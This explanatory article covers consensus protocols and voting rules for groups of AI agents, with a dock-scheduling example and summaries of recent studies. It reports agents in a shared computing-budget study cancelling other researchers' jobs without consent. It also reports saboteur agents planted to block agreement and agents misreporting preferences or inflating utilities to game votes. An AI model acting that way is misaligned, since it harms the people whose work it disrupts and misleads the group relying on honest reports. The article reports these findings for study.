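# Consensus algorithms for fair and responsible collective decisions among AI agents

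## What a group of AI agents decides, and what fair and responsible mean

An AI agent is a program that perceives its surroundings, chooses among actions and acts toward a goal. Agents that share a budget, a calendar or a plan cannot all get their way, so they need a procedure for turning their separate views into a collective decision, meaning one outcome that binds or affects all of them. Computer scientists have worked on such procedures, called consensus algorithms, since about 1980. Many newer procedures borrow from the theory of voting, which goes back to the eighteenth century. More recently, the members of these groups have come to include LLM agents, in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) makes the choices. An LLM agent can follow, or fail to follow, an argument that another member makes in plain English.

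*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates group decisions such as a dinner order, in which four colleagues' AI assistants share one delivery cart and $92. One colleague, Darius, has celiac disease. His notes ask the group to get him two plain gluten-free sides instead of spending the budget on certified gluten-free dishes, because he wants the others to eat properly first. An order that follows his notes costs $91.90. The assistants can message one another, but only the one that opened the cart can pay. Across 25 scenarios covering shared meals and group trips, a single agent serving everybody honoured the special request in 88 percent of runs with the model Claude Opus 5, while teams with one assistant per person did so in 44 percent. Across four models, the request had been sent to the paying assistant in at least 94 percent of the teams' completed orders, but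 it was in the text that assistant was working from in only 47 to 67 percent.

Agent teams were ordinary products by late 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started from 47 lemmas of an earlier proof, which had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. Google (2026) offers a framework in which teams work on a problem for hours or days. The AI Village, a long-running project, has grown from four agents to 27. Kozobarich (2026) followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

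The Fermat agents had a common goal, a lead to hand out work and a program to check each proof, so they didn't have to decide whose wishes came first. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result. They struggle when they meet as peers with their own goals and no hierarchy, as the four dinner assistants did.

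### Three kinds of question

Suppose seven delivery agents share a loading dock. They have to pick a radio channel, find out whether a bridge on their route is open to vans, and set a loading schedule. A good procedure for one of these tasks can be a bad one for another, even though each task ends in a single answer for all seven agents.

Any radio channel will do, as long as all seven agents pick the same one. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this kind of agreement. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and a group succeeded if all its members ended on the same starting number. No number scored better than any other. Groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, running on the small open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 41.6 percent of 600 runs without a saboteur.

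A newer test, reported in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), had better results. Agents had to decide which of them would take which goal, and with five of the seven models tested, they agreed on more than 90 percent of conflicts in the first round. Most of those conflicts involved only two agents, so the results are only loosely comparable. The task also differed slightly from the radio-channel kind, because some assignments get the work done sooner than others. Letting the language models settle the conflicts, instead of using a fixed rule based on the agents' index numbers, cut the average finishing time by 0.28 to 2.76 steps, depending on the model.

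Whether the bridge is open doesn't depend on what the agents think, so the procedure should find the correct answer. Compromise makes that harder. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* attributes agent teams' poor use of their best-informed members to a tendency to average expert and non-expert views. This tendency grew with team size and was associated with worse performance, although teams that compromised more were also better at resisting members who tried to mislead them.

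The agents disagree about the loading schedule because they want different things, and there is no fact to discover that would settle it. Their interests may conflict (everyone would like to load first), or they may weigh values differently (some put punctuality above saving fuel, others the reverse). Compromise is a reasonable aim here, and somebody has to decide how much one agent's loss counts against another's gain.

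*RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested six voting rules on both a conflict and a question of fact, using three agents that ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model. In the conflict, the agents divided three goods that they valued differently. When a proposal needed everyone's vote, the group reached no decision in 93 percent of rounds and kept its previous division. The worst-off agent ended with 88 percent of what the best-off agent got, but the group reached only 48 percent of the benefit available. When each agent scored every proposal on a five-point scale and the highest total won, the worst-off agent got 67 percent of what the best-off agent got, and the group reached 80 percent of the benefit available. In the factual task, the agents predicted a film rating from data split among them, and the only measure was the distance of their prediction from the true rating. This task has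 no trade-off between evenness and total benefit, because no agent gains from a wrong prediction.

Majority rule needs a different defence for each kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives three arguments for using it to decide between two options. Majority rule treats all voters and both options alike. It is right more often than a single member, if the members judge independently and better than chance. And it produces the most total benefit, if everyone has the same amount at stake. The accuracy argument doesn't apply to a loading schedule, because there is no independently correct answer, and the total-benefit argument fails if a delay would do more harm to one van's cargo than another's, as with frozen fish and bricks.

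### Seven agents and three schedules

A judgment is a member's view about what is true, such as that the bridge is closed. A member has a preference when it favours one option over another. A ranking puts all the options in order of preference, and a utility is a number for how good an option is for a member. "Value" has two meanings. In ethics, a value is a standard by which options are better or worse, such as safety or punctuality. In work on agreement protocols, a value is any item the members might settle on, such as channel 17.

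Let the dock have three possible loading schedules, with these utilities for the seven agents:

| Agents | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 10 | 5 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Two agents | 2 | 7 | 4 | B, C, A |
| Two agents | 1 | 3 | 6 | C, B, A |

A profile is the full list of what all seven agents report. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile and returns one outcome for the group. If each agent submits one of the six possible rankings of three schedules, there are 6⁷, or 279,936, possible profiles. A rule assigns A, B or C to each profile, so there are 3 to the power of 279,936 possible rules. Most are absurd, and much of voting theory consists of requirements that narrow them down.

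One widely accepted requirement is Pareto efficiency, which means that no alternative would make some member better off without making another worse off. A fourth schedule worth 4, 6 and 2 to the three groups of agents would fail, since B gives every agent more. A, B and C all pass, because each is the clear favourite of at least two agents, who would be worse off under any other schedule. The requirement therefore rules out bad options but does not settle the choice among A, B and C.

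Utilities carry more information than rankings. The three agents in the top row would still rank the schedules A, B, C if A were worth 5.1 to them instead of 10, but they would have little reason to push for it. Using that information requires assuming that a 7 for one agent means as much as a 7 for another. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded the modern theory of collective choice, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen answered that a planner ranking outcomes by welfare may be justified in using comparable measurements. The table treats utilities as comparable, as Sen allows. This assumption is easier to make for software agents because a designer can impose a common scale, but it is also riskier because an agent can report an inflated number.

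Each of the three schedules in this table wins under some well-regarded procedure, depending on whether the procedure is based on first choices, whole rankings or the worst-off member. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (2026) found that the rule also matters in working groups of agents. When the voting rule changed but the agents' roles and the students' tasks stayed the same, there were changes in how far votes shifted and which role's proposal tended to win.

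### Two senses of consensus

Engineers usually use "consensus" to mean that everyone holds the same value. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which a group reaches consensus if all the honest agents hold the same number by the final round. The honest agents are all those except the ones the experimenters planted to prevent agreement. An observer can check for consensus by comparing the honest agents' numbers, without knowing what any agent wants.

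In everyday speech and in research on negotiation, consensus means an outcome that everyone can accept. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), for example, describes negotiation as a search for "a mutually acceptable compromise or consensus" between agents whose goals conflict.

Either can exist without the other. All seven delivery agents might record schedule A as the group's decision, although four of them rank it last. They might also find B tolerable while still disagreeing about which schedule is best. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes a 1994 case in which a citizens' task force on public housing spent a year reaching a decision by consensus, and some members later said they were unhappy with it. The following year the group switched to voting with a two-thirds threshold. Members felt they had more influence, until some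 began to stay away on purpose to block votes.

The same ambiguity appears in the literature on LLM agents. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), which covers procedures where agents read one another's answers and revise their own, notes that papers do not always seem to use "consensus" and "majority voting" in the same way. A reported consensus rate may therefore count identical answers, sincere acceptance or a bare majority, depending on how the study defines consensus.

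### Fair to whom, and who answers

Fairness can be a property of the procedure, the outcome, or each member's influence. A procedure is fair in a minimal sense if the result does not depend on who cast which vote. Majority voting meets that standard. But if three of five agents always vote together, the other two lose whenever they disagree with the three, even though every vote counts equally.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) measures a member's influence by its decision share, the probability that the group chooses that member's favourite. In one example, two children share three car seats. One child always gets the back right seat, her second choice, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. They may be about equally satisfied, but only one of them ever sits in front. The paper proposes giving each of N members control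 of 1/N of the probability, to place on that member's favourite. It also proves that equal influence in this sense can conflict with fairness defined by outcomes, so a designer has to choose between them.

Their case for equal influence rests largely on evidence about people. In one example, a woman left traffic court angry because the judge had not heard her argument, even though he had dismissed her ticket. Such evidence applies to programs only to the extent that each program represents a person.

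The agents in a group and the people its decision affects are often different parties, and treating one well does not guarantee that the other is treated well. Paliskara and colleagues also had agents share an overnight computing budget on behalf of different researchers. Agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group. In their simulated clinic, every urgent patient who called had an agent, but the patient whose routine appointment had to move had none, so a vote among the agents would have left that patient out. However, a booking counted as a success only if the displaced patient also got a new appointment. The loading dock's neighbours, whom an early schedule would wake, are also left out, since the table of utilities has no row for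 them.

"Responsible" also has two meanings. One is that a decision meets ethical standards. In *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) distinguish standards based on consequences, on duties and rights, and on an agent's character. At the dock, a standard based on consequences might favour the schedule with the least total delay, while one based on duties and rights might forbid any schedule that cuts into drivers' legal rest. Yu and colleagues treat ethical decisions by groups as a separate problem from those by individuals, and cite the argument that a group needs rules even if its members behave well. Later evidence is consistent with this. In a 2026 study that Paliskara and colleagues cite, simulated firms staffed by agent teams were more effective than single agents but less aligned, meaning less faithful to what people intend.

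Responsibility can also mean that someone must answer for the result by explaining it and putting it right. Adding agents can make that harder. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent with Claude Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues consider this consistent with no agent taking charge of priorities. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size. Even if a lead decides whose job runs first, the researcher whose job never ran may find that no single member is responsible for the outcome, a problem called a responsibility gap.

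## Protocols for settling on one shared value

Without a lead agent to settle a question by announcing the answer, a group needs a protocol, meaning fixed rules for what each agent sends to the others and how it changes its own value in response. If the value is a number, the agents can repeatedly average their values, and each agent's influence on the result can be calculated exactly.

### Repeated averaging

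In each round, every agent looks at the numbers held by some of the others, its neighbours, and replaces its own number with a weighted average of theirs and its own. If xᵢ(k) is agent i's number after k rounds and there are n agents, the rule is

xᵢ(k+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(k) + wᵢ₂x₂(k) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(k)

The weight wᵢⱼ measures how much agent i relies on agent j. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) traces the idea to the psychologist John French, who wanted to measure power in groups. The method is usually named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed the general form in 1974 as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates.

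Suppose three delivery agents estimate how many minutes a van takes to load, starting from 10, 36 and 20. Agent 2 receives the estimates of both other agents, while agents 1 and 3 receive only agent 2's. Each agent then averages its own estimate with those it receives. Agent 1's next estimate is (10 + 36)/2 = 23, and agent 2's is (10 + 36 + 20)/3 = 22.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
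| Start | 10 | 36 | 20 |
| 1 | 23 | 22 | 28 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 24.3 | 25 |
| 3 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| Limit | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The group converges on 24, although the mean of the starting estimates is 22. Agent 2's starting estimate has a 3/7 share in the result and the other two have 2/7 each, so the result is 2/7 × 10 + 3/7 × 36 + 2/7 × 20 = 24. These are the only shares that another round of averaging leaves unchanged. Agent 2's new share, for example, is half of agent 1's, a third of its own and half of agent 3's, which again comes to 3/7. French called such a share social power. Agent 2 has 1.5 times as much social power as either of the others because its position is more central, even though its information is no better.

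The group ends on the plain mean if the weights each agent receives, from itself and from others, also add up to 1. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) uses weights of this kind. In the example, agent 2 receives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2, or 4/3. If agents 1 and 3 cut the weight they give agent 2 to 1/3 and keep 2/3 for their own numbers, every agent receives 1 and the group ends on the mean, 22. When some agents have more listeners than others, a designer has to choose the weights so that every agent has equal influence.

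An average never lies outside the range of the numbers that went into it, so the gap between the highest and lowest estimates can't grow. But it might never close. For example, two agents that each copy the other's number will swap numbers forever. Agents can prevent this by giving some weight to their own numbers. If every agent does so, the group reaches agreement from any starting point exactly when at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

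An agent that puts all its weight on itself never changes its value. If agent 1 does this, the whole group ends on 10. If agents 1 and 3 both do it, the group never agrees, and agent 2 ends on 15, halfway between them, regardless of its starting value of 36. Repeated averaging therefore favors agents that ignore the others. This also holds when the numbers represent ethical values, such as how much safety should count against punctuality.

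### How LLM agents depart from averaging

Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas gave LLM agents averaging weights as instructions. Five agents with roles such as security reviewer and cost optimizer planned the software for an emergency medical app, stating their positions on six design choices as numbers between 0 and 1. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8. Eight of nine runs reached agreement within the set tolerance, in 9 to 18 rounds. The ninth, with Claude, was slightly outside the tolerance when its budget ran out.

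The agents converged more slowly than the formula predicts. With all five connected, the chosen weights should cut disagreement to a quarter of its previous level in each round, but the Claude agents cut it only to about three quarters. Among the GPT agents, disagreement sometimes rose again late in the discussion, when they were hearing from everyone and needed only small adjustments. The prompt also included a request to move toward consensus in every round. In tests without that request, disagreement often grew, so the agreement depended heavily on the prompt.

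*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their stated confidence in a claim in a single update. Each model saw a chat history in which it appeared to have stated its confidence, then read another agent's figure and gave a new one. The 45 claims included truths, unsettled questions and popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Depending on the model, 22 to 68 percent of updates fell outside the range between the two figures, which can't happen with averaging. Some of this was drift that occurred even without a message from another agent. When only updates that went against that drift were counted, the proportion was 4 to 38 percent.

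These departures add up over a discussion. In groups of 12 agents that talked for eight rounds, changing who could hear whom moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Groups running on Qwen2.5-7B ended with an average confidence of 0.73, and groups on Llama-3.1-8B with 0.14. This part of the test used only two false claims. Departing from averaging can also help, since averaging that preserves the group's mean would have kept the Llama groups at their initial level of belief in the false claims.

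Stubborn members also had a different effect than in the formula. Dhayalkar used the measured updates to simulate groups of 10,000 agents and fixed up to a tenth of them at 95 percent confidence in the true answer. These agents moved the group's average by at most 0.15, but they often prevented agreement. With the Llama model, the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 100 percent to zero.

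### Agreement when some members lie

Averaging does not work for choosing a radio channel. If half the agents propose channel 3 and half propose channel 17, the mean is channel 10, which nobody proposed and may already be taken. Averaging also depends on honest reports, since an agent that keeps sending 1,000 will raise everyone's loading estimate.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed the problem of dishonest members as a story about generals camped around a city. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some may be traitors. Computer scientists have since used the term "Byzantine agent" for a member that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different members different things.

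A consensus protocol needs safety and liveness. Safety means that honest agents never settle on different values, and usually also that an honest agent proposed the value they settle on. Liveness means that they eventually settle. A protocol can easily achieve safety alone by never deciding, or liveness alone by having each agent pick a value at random.

If one of three agents may be lying, no protocol can guarantee both that the honest agents choose the same value and that they choose the announcer's value when the announcer is honest. Suppose agent 1 announces a channel. Agent 2 hears "channel 5" from agent 1, but agent 3 reports having heard "channel 9". If agent 3 is lying, agent 2 should choose 5, to match agent 1. If agent 1 is lying and sent two different numbers, agent 2 should choose the same channel as agent 3. Agent 2 can't tell which case it is in, because it receives the same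 messages in both. Trusting agent 1 whenever reports conflict doesn't help, because in the second case agent 3 would follow the same rule and choose 9 while agent 2 chose 5.

A fourth agent solves the problem, because each of the three listeners can then compare three reports and go with the majority. In general, a group of N agents can tolerate B Byzantine agents only if N ≥ 3B + 1. The seven delivery agents can therefore tolerate two liars but not three. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* gives two further conditions from the classical theory. Exact agreement takes at least B + 1 rounds of messages, so the delivery agents need at least three rounds to tolerate two liars. And if some agents can't message each other directly, the network must stay connected after any 2B agents are removed.

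For numbers, agents can protect themselves with a filter. Each honest agent discards the B highest and the B lowest values it receives and works with the rest. Suppose the seven agents report these loading times, and up to two of them may be lying:

18, 20, 21, 23, 25, 50, 50

The plain mean is 29.6, which is higher than any of the first five reports. With B = 2, the filter discards 18, 20 and both 50s. The mean of the remaining three is 23, fairly close to the first five reports' mean of 21.4.

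The filter removes any false number that is higher than every honest one. For such a number to remain, the B numbers discarded from the top would also have to be false, which would require B + 1 liars. The same holds at the bottom. Liars can still shift the result within the honest range. If the two had reported 25 instead of 50, the filter would have left the same three numbers, and their reports would not have looked suspicious.

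### Tests with saboteurs and with stronger models

Although a suitable algorithm exists in theory, language models won't necessarily follow one when a prompt asks them to agree. In the number-matching test by Berdoz and colleagues, each agent proposed a number in every round, gave a short justification and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Without a saboteur, the overall success rate was 41.6 percent, the average of 67.4 percent with Qwen3-14B and 15.8 percent with Qwen3-8B. The overall rate fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of sixteen.

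Most failures were timeouts, and the agents rarely settled on an invalid value, so in classical terms they lacked liveness more than safety. With Qwen3-14B, 75.4 percent of groups succeeded when the prompt didn't mention saboteurs, but only 59.1 percent did when it warned that there might be some, even though there were none. Adding one to four real saboteurs to eight honest agents caused more stalling, but still little agreement on invalid values. These saboteurs were weaker than full Byzantine agents because they had to send everyone the same message.

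*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* tested the filter on a similar task, with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B. Ordinary code removed the extreme proposals before they reached the model. The table gives the percentage of runs in which all honest agents ended on the same number. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

| Temperature | Saboteurs | Without filter | With filter |
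|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 90 |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of around 72 percent. The unfiltered results also look very noisy. For example, at a temperature of 0.5, four saboteurs did less damage than two. However, the main comparison used 30 runs per setting and also found agreement in nearly all filtered runs. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to chance, though its size is uncertain.

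It is unclear how well the filter would work against a cleverer opponent. The saboteurs had instructions to push the group toward very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes, and they didn't know about the filter. This probably explains why it kept working even with more saboteurs than N ≥ 3B + 1 allows. A saboteur who proposed numbers from the middle of the honest agents' range might have got past it.

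Most of what LLM agents discuss can't be sorted from lowest to highest. Answers can be ranked by confidence instead, but relying on the confidence each agent reports assumes that dishonest agents will report theirs truthfully. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which adapts trimming filters to LLM teams, the agent receiving an answer works out the confidence score. A dishonest agent then can't give itself a high score, although it can still try to write a convincing answer.

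Stronger models do much better at plain agreement. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) had groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents try to agree on either 0 or 1, with each agent able to message only its neighbours. Groups running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed every time, those on Gemini 2.5 Pro 99 percent of the time, and those on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku 69 percent of the time. Agreeing on one of two values is easier than agreeing on one of 51 numbers, but four agents picking at random would still all match only one time in eight, and sixteen almost never.

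The same models succeeded less often when neighbours had to choose different groups from a limited set, as they might when dividing up roles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's teams succeeded in 58 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 39 percent. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the low agreement rates of the small Qwen models are a poor guide to current systems. But neither Grötschla and colleagues nor Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas included saboteurs, so their results don't show how well groups of stronger models cope with a dishonest member.

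### When a majority doesn't last

In classical protocols such as Paxos, which keeps copies of a database consistent, a value that a majority has accepted is permanent. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so a later majority always includes a member that knows the earlier decision. LLM agents break this guarantee because they change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After reading the others' reasoning, the first agent finds a mistake in its own and switches to 13, which makes 13 the majority answer. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned 17, which is wrong.

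Many systems run a fixed number of rounds and wait for every agent in each round, so a round takes as long as its slowest agent. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the slowest of three models took an average of 371 seconds per round, compared with 6 seconds for the fastest.

Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean to stop as soon as an agreement looks stable:

1. A leader sends the task to all agents and collects answers until a majority has replied.
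2. It sends those answers, with their reasoning, to every agent, and each agent returns a revised answer.
3. It checks whether at least α agents now give the same answer. This minimum is the quorum.
4. If the same answer keeps its quorum for β rounds in a row, the leader returns it and cancels any work still in progress. Otherwise the agents revise again.

The default for three agents is α = 2 and β = 2. In the example, 17 has a quorum in the first round but loses it in the second. The count then starts again with 13, which becomes the group's answer if it still has two supporters in the third round.

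Requiring a second round raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 85 percent (β = 1) to about 98 percent (β = 2). Raising β to 3 or 4 did not improve accuracy further, while the time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds at β = 1 to 9.7 seconds at β = 4.

Aegean cut the average response time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 compared with a system that waits for every agent. The factor of 20 came from AIME problems under the heaviest load, against a version of that system that allowed six rounds. With commercial models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the factor was 2.7 to 6.2. Aegean's accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the other system's. The biggest loss was on olympiad problems, where Aegean scored 47 percent and the other system scored 49.5 percent.

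Aegean's proof that answers never get worse from one round to the next depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a failing agent stops responding and never sends false information, so Aegean offers no protection against Byzantine agents. The second is that an agent shown several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B the work of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Llama's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 3 to 54 percent. However, DeepSeek-R1 had got 70 percent right, so on at least one problem in seven Llama answered wrongly despite being given a correct solution. An answer may also last for two rounds because of conformity, the tendency of agents to adopt the majority's view simply because most agents hold it.

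### What agreement leaves out

A stable agreement can be wrong. Ruan and colleagues also ran five open-weight models on olympiad problems and varied the quorum. Accuracy was about 43 percent with a quorum of three. Requiring all five to give the same answer took more time and did not raise accuracy.

Agreement also does not make an outcome acceptable to the members. A Byzantine protocol requires only that honest agents end on the same value and that one of them proposed it. Each of the three loading schedules is some agent's first choice, so any of them, even A, would meet these requirements.

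Filters can make things worse for a minority. The same seven loading times, 18, 20, 21, 23, 25, 50 and 50, could all be honest if the two agents that reported 50 have refrigerated vans, which take that long to load. The filter would still discard both reports, just as it would discard a saboteur's, and the group would settle on 23 minutes, less than half the time those vans need. Setting B cautiously high increases this risk, because the filter then removes more honest reports.

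*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* includes a test of that kind of caution, with a filter set to remove six values from each end even though there were no saboteurs. Agreement rose from 60 to 100 percent of ten runs. Discarding honest numbers did no harm there, since no agent cared which number won. It is also fairly safe when agents measure the same thing, such as the temperature in a warehouse, because honest readings should be close together. It is riskier when agents report what they need, because honest reports may differ by any amount and the agents furthest from the rest may have the most to lose.

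## Voting rules and how they can be gamed

A voting rule is a kind of aggregation rule. Unlike an agreement protocol, it chooses among the three loading schedules based on what the agents want. The best-known voting rules differ in which parts of the agents' preferences they use.

### Five ways to count the same preferences

Under plurality voting, each agent names its favourite and the option with the most votes wins. At the dock, A gets 3 votes and B and C get 2 each. A wins even though four of the seven agents rank it last, because plurality counts only first choices.

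The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses each voter's whole ranking. With three options, an option earns 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for each last place.

| Schedule | Three agents (A, B, C) | Two agents (B, C, A) | Two agents (C, B, A) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
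| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

B wins easily, because no agent ranks it last.

Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time. An option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet. B is the Condorcet winner here because it beats A by 4 to 3 and C by 5 to 2. C also beats A by 4 to 3, so A, the plurality winner, loses to both of the other schedules.

In approval voting, each agent votes for every option it finds acceptable, so the result depends on what counts as acceptable. If the agents approve of schedules with a utility of at least 6, each approves only its favourite and A wins with 3 votes. If the threshold is 5, B wins with 5 votes. If it is 4, C wins with all 7 votes. A developer who sets the threshold in the agents' instructions could therefore decide the vote, perhaps without noticing.

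Instant runoff voting eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, transfers those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeats this until one option is left. At the dock, B and C tie for elimination with two first-place votes each. Whichever is eliminated, its votes go to the other, which then beats A by 4 to 3. The tie-breaking rule therefore determines whether B or C wins.

### Majorities that go in a circle

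B's clear win in the pairwise votes is partly luck, because some groups have no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives a minimal example with three voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose two out of three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of those produce a cycle like this.

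A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the group first decides between A and B, A wins that vote but then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, A wins in the end, and if it starts with A and C, B does. Some rules deal with cycles by accepting the largest majorities first and ignoring any that would complete a cycle, but that doesn't help here because all three majorities are 2 to 1. Majorities can also contradict one another when a group votes on logically linked questions, such as whether a rule applies and whether someone broke it.

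### Arrow's theorem

Other voting rules avoid cycles but have faults of their own. Instead of examining them one by one, Kenneth Arrow listed what a good rule should do and asked which rules would qualify. His theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. It has five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible profile of rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
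- If every member prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's comparison of two options depends only on how the members compare those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of at least two members chooses among at least three options. Pairwise majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the independence condition. If the three agents that favour A swapped B and C in their rankings, B's total would drop to 6, level with A's, although no agent had changed its ranking of A relative to B.

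The proof uses the same three rankings as the cycle and starts with a rule that meets the first four conditions. A set of agents is decisive if the group ranking follows them whenever they all prefer one option to another, whatever the other agents report. The set of all seven delivery agents is decisive because the group ranking has to follow a unanimous preference.

Now split any decisive set into two parts, X and Y. Suppose that X's agents rank the schedules A, B, C, that Y's rank them B, C, A, and that any remaining agents rank them C, A, B. X and Y both prefer B to C, so the group ranking has B above C. A must also go somewhere in that ranking:

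- If A is above C, X has prevailed against everyone else, since only X's agents prefer A to C.
- If A is level with C or below it, then A is also below B. Y has then prevailed against everyone else, since only Y's agents prefer B to A.

The independence condition implies that whichever part prevailed would prevail again in any profile where each agent ranks those two schedules as before.

Power over one pair of schedules then extends to other pairs. Suppose X prevailed for A over C, X's agents rank the schedules A, C, B, and everyone else puts C first. The group ranking has A above C because X prevails, and C above B because every agent ranks them that way. So it also has A above B, however the other agents compare those two. Similar steps show that X is decisive for every pair. Any decisive set of two or more agents therefore contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating the argument reduces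 the seven agents to a single decisive agent, who is a dictator.

The theorem shows only that each rule violates a condition for some profile, and that profile may be rare. At the dock, for example, pairwise majority voting produces a good ranking of B, C, A. The theorem doesn't apply to choices between two options, where majority voting meets all the conditions.

The wider meaning of Arrow's theorem is disputed. The political scientist William Riker concluded that democracy makes no sense if it means government by the will of the people. Others reply that no rule should have to meet all of Arrow's conditions, and Arrow himself accepted that they are not always desirable. Independence is the easiest one to question. If an agent ranks a third option between A and B, this may be a sign, though not a reliable one, that it strongly prefers one to the other, but a rule that meets the independence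 condition cannot use that information.

### Voting for something other than the favourite

A group that only needs a winner can do without a full ranking, but its agents may then have reason to misreport their preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem, in 1973 and 1975, about rules that always choose exactly one winner from the agents' rankings and under which at least three different options can win. Every such rule either has a dictator or is open to manipulation, which means that in some profile an agent can get a result it prefers by reporting a false ranking.

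The result is closely related to Arrow's theorem. If no agent could manipulate a voting rule, the rule could be used to build a group ranking by moving each pair of options to the top of every agent's list and seeing which one wins. That ranking would meet all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, so the rule would have to have a dictator.

Plurality voting at the dock is easy to manipulate. If the two agents that rank C first vote for B, then B beats A by 4 to 3, and each of the two gets a utility of 3 instead of 1. Both have to switch, because a single switch would only produce a tie between A and B. The two agents that rank B first could likewise vote for C and get 4 instead of 2. But if both pairs switch, B and C still have two votes each, and A wins.

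Manipulation therefore requires some knowledge of how others will vote. LLM agents often have it, because many systems let them vote repeatedly and see the results. In the RoundTable experiments, for example, Cho and colleagues showed agents all the votes from the previous round. But the gpt-4o-mini agents were not skilled bargainers. Depending on the voting rule, only 19 to 35 percent of the divisions of goods they proposed were better for themselves than the existing one. This is partly because good divisions were already in place. Stronger models would probably do better.

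The theorem does not establish how often manipulation is possible. Under the Borda count, for example, no set of delivery agents with the same ranking could gain by lying. The agents that favour C can't raise it above 6 points, and B gets 7 from the other five agents alone. In other groups, a single agent can gain by lying. Suppose one agent ranks four options P, Q, R, S and two agents rank them R, Q, S, P. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, R wins with 7 points to Q's 6. But if the first agent reports Q, P, S, R, then Q, which it prefers to R, wins by 7 to 6.

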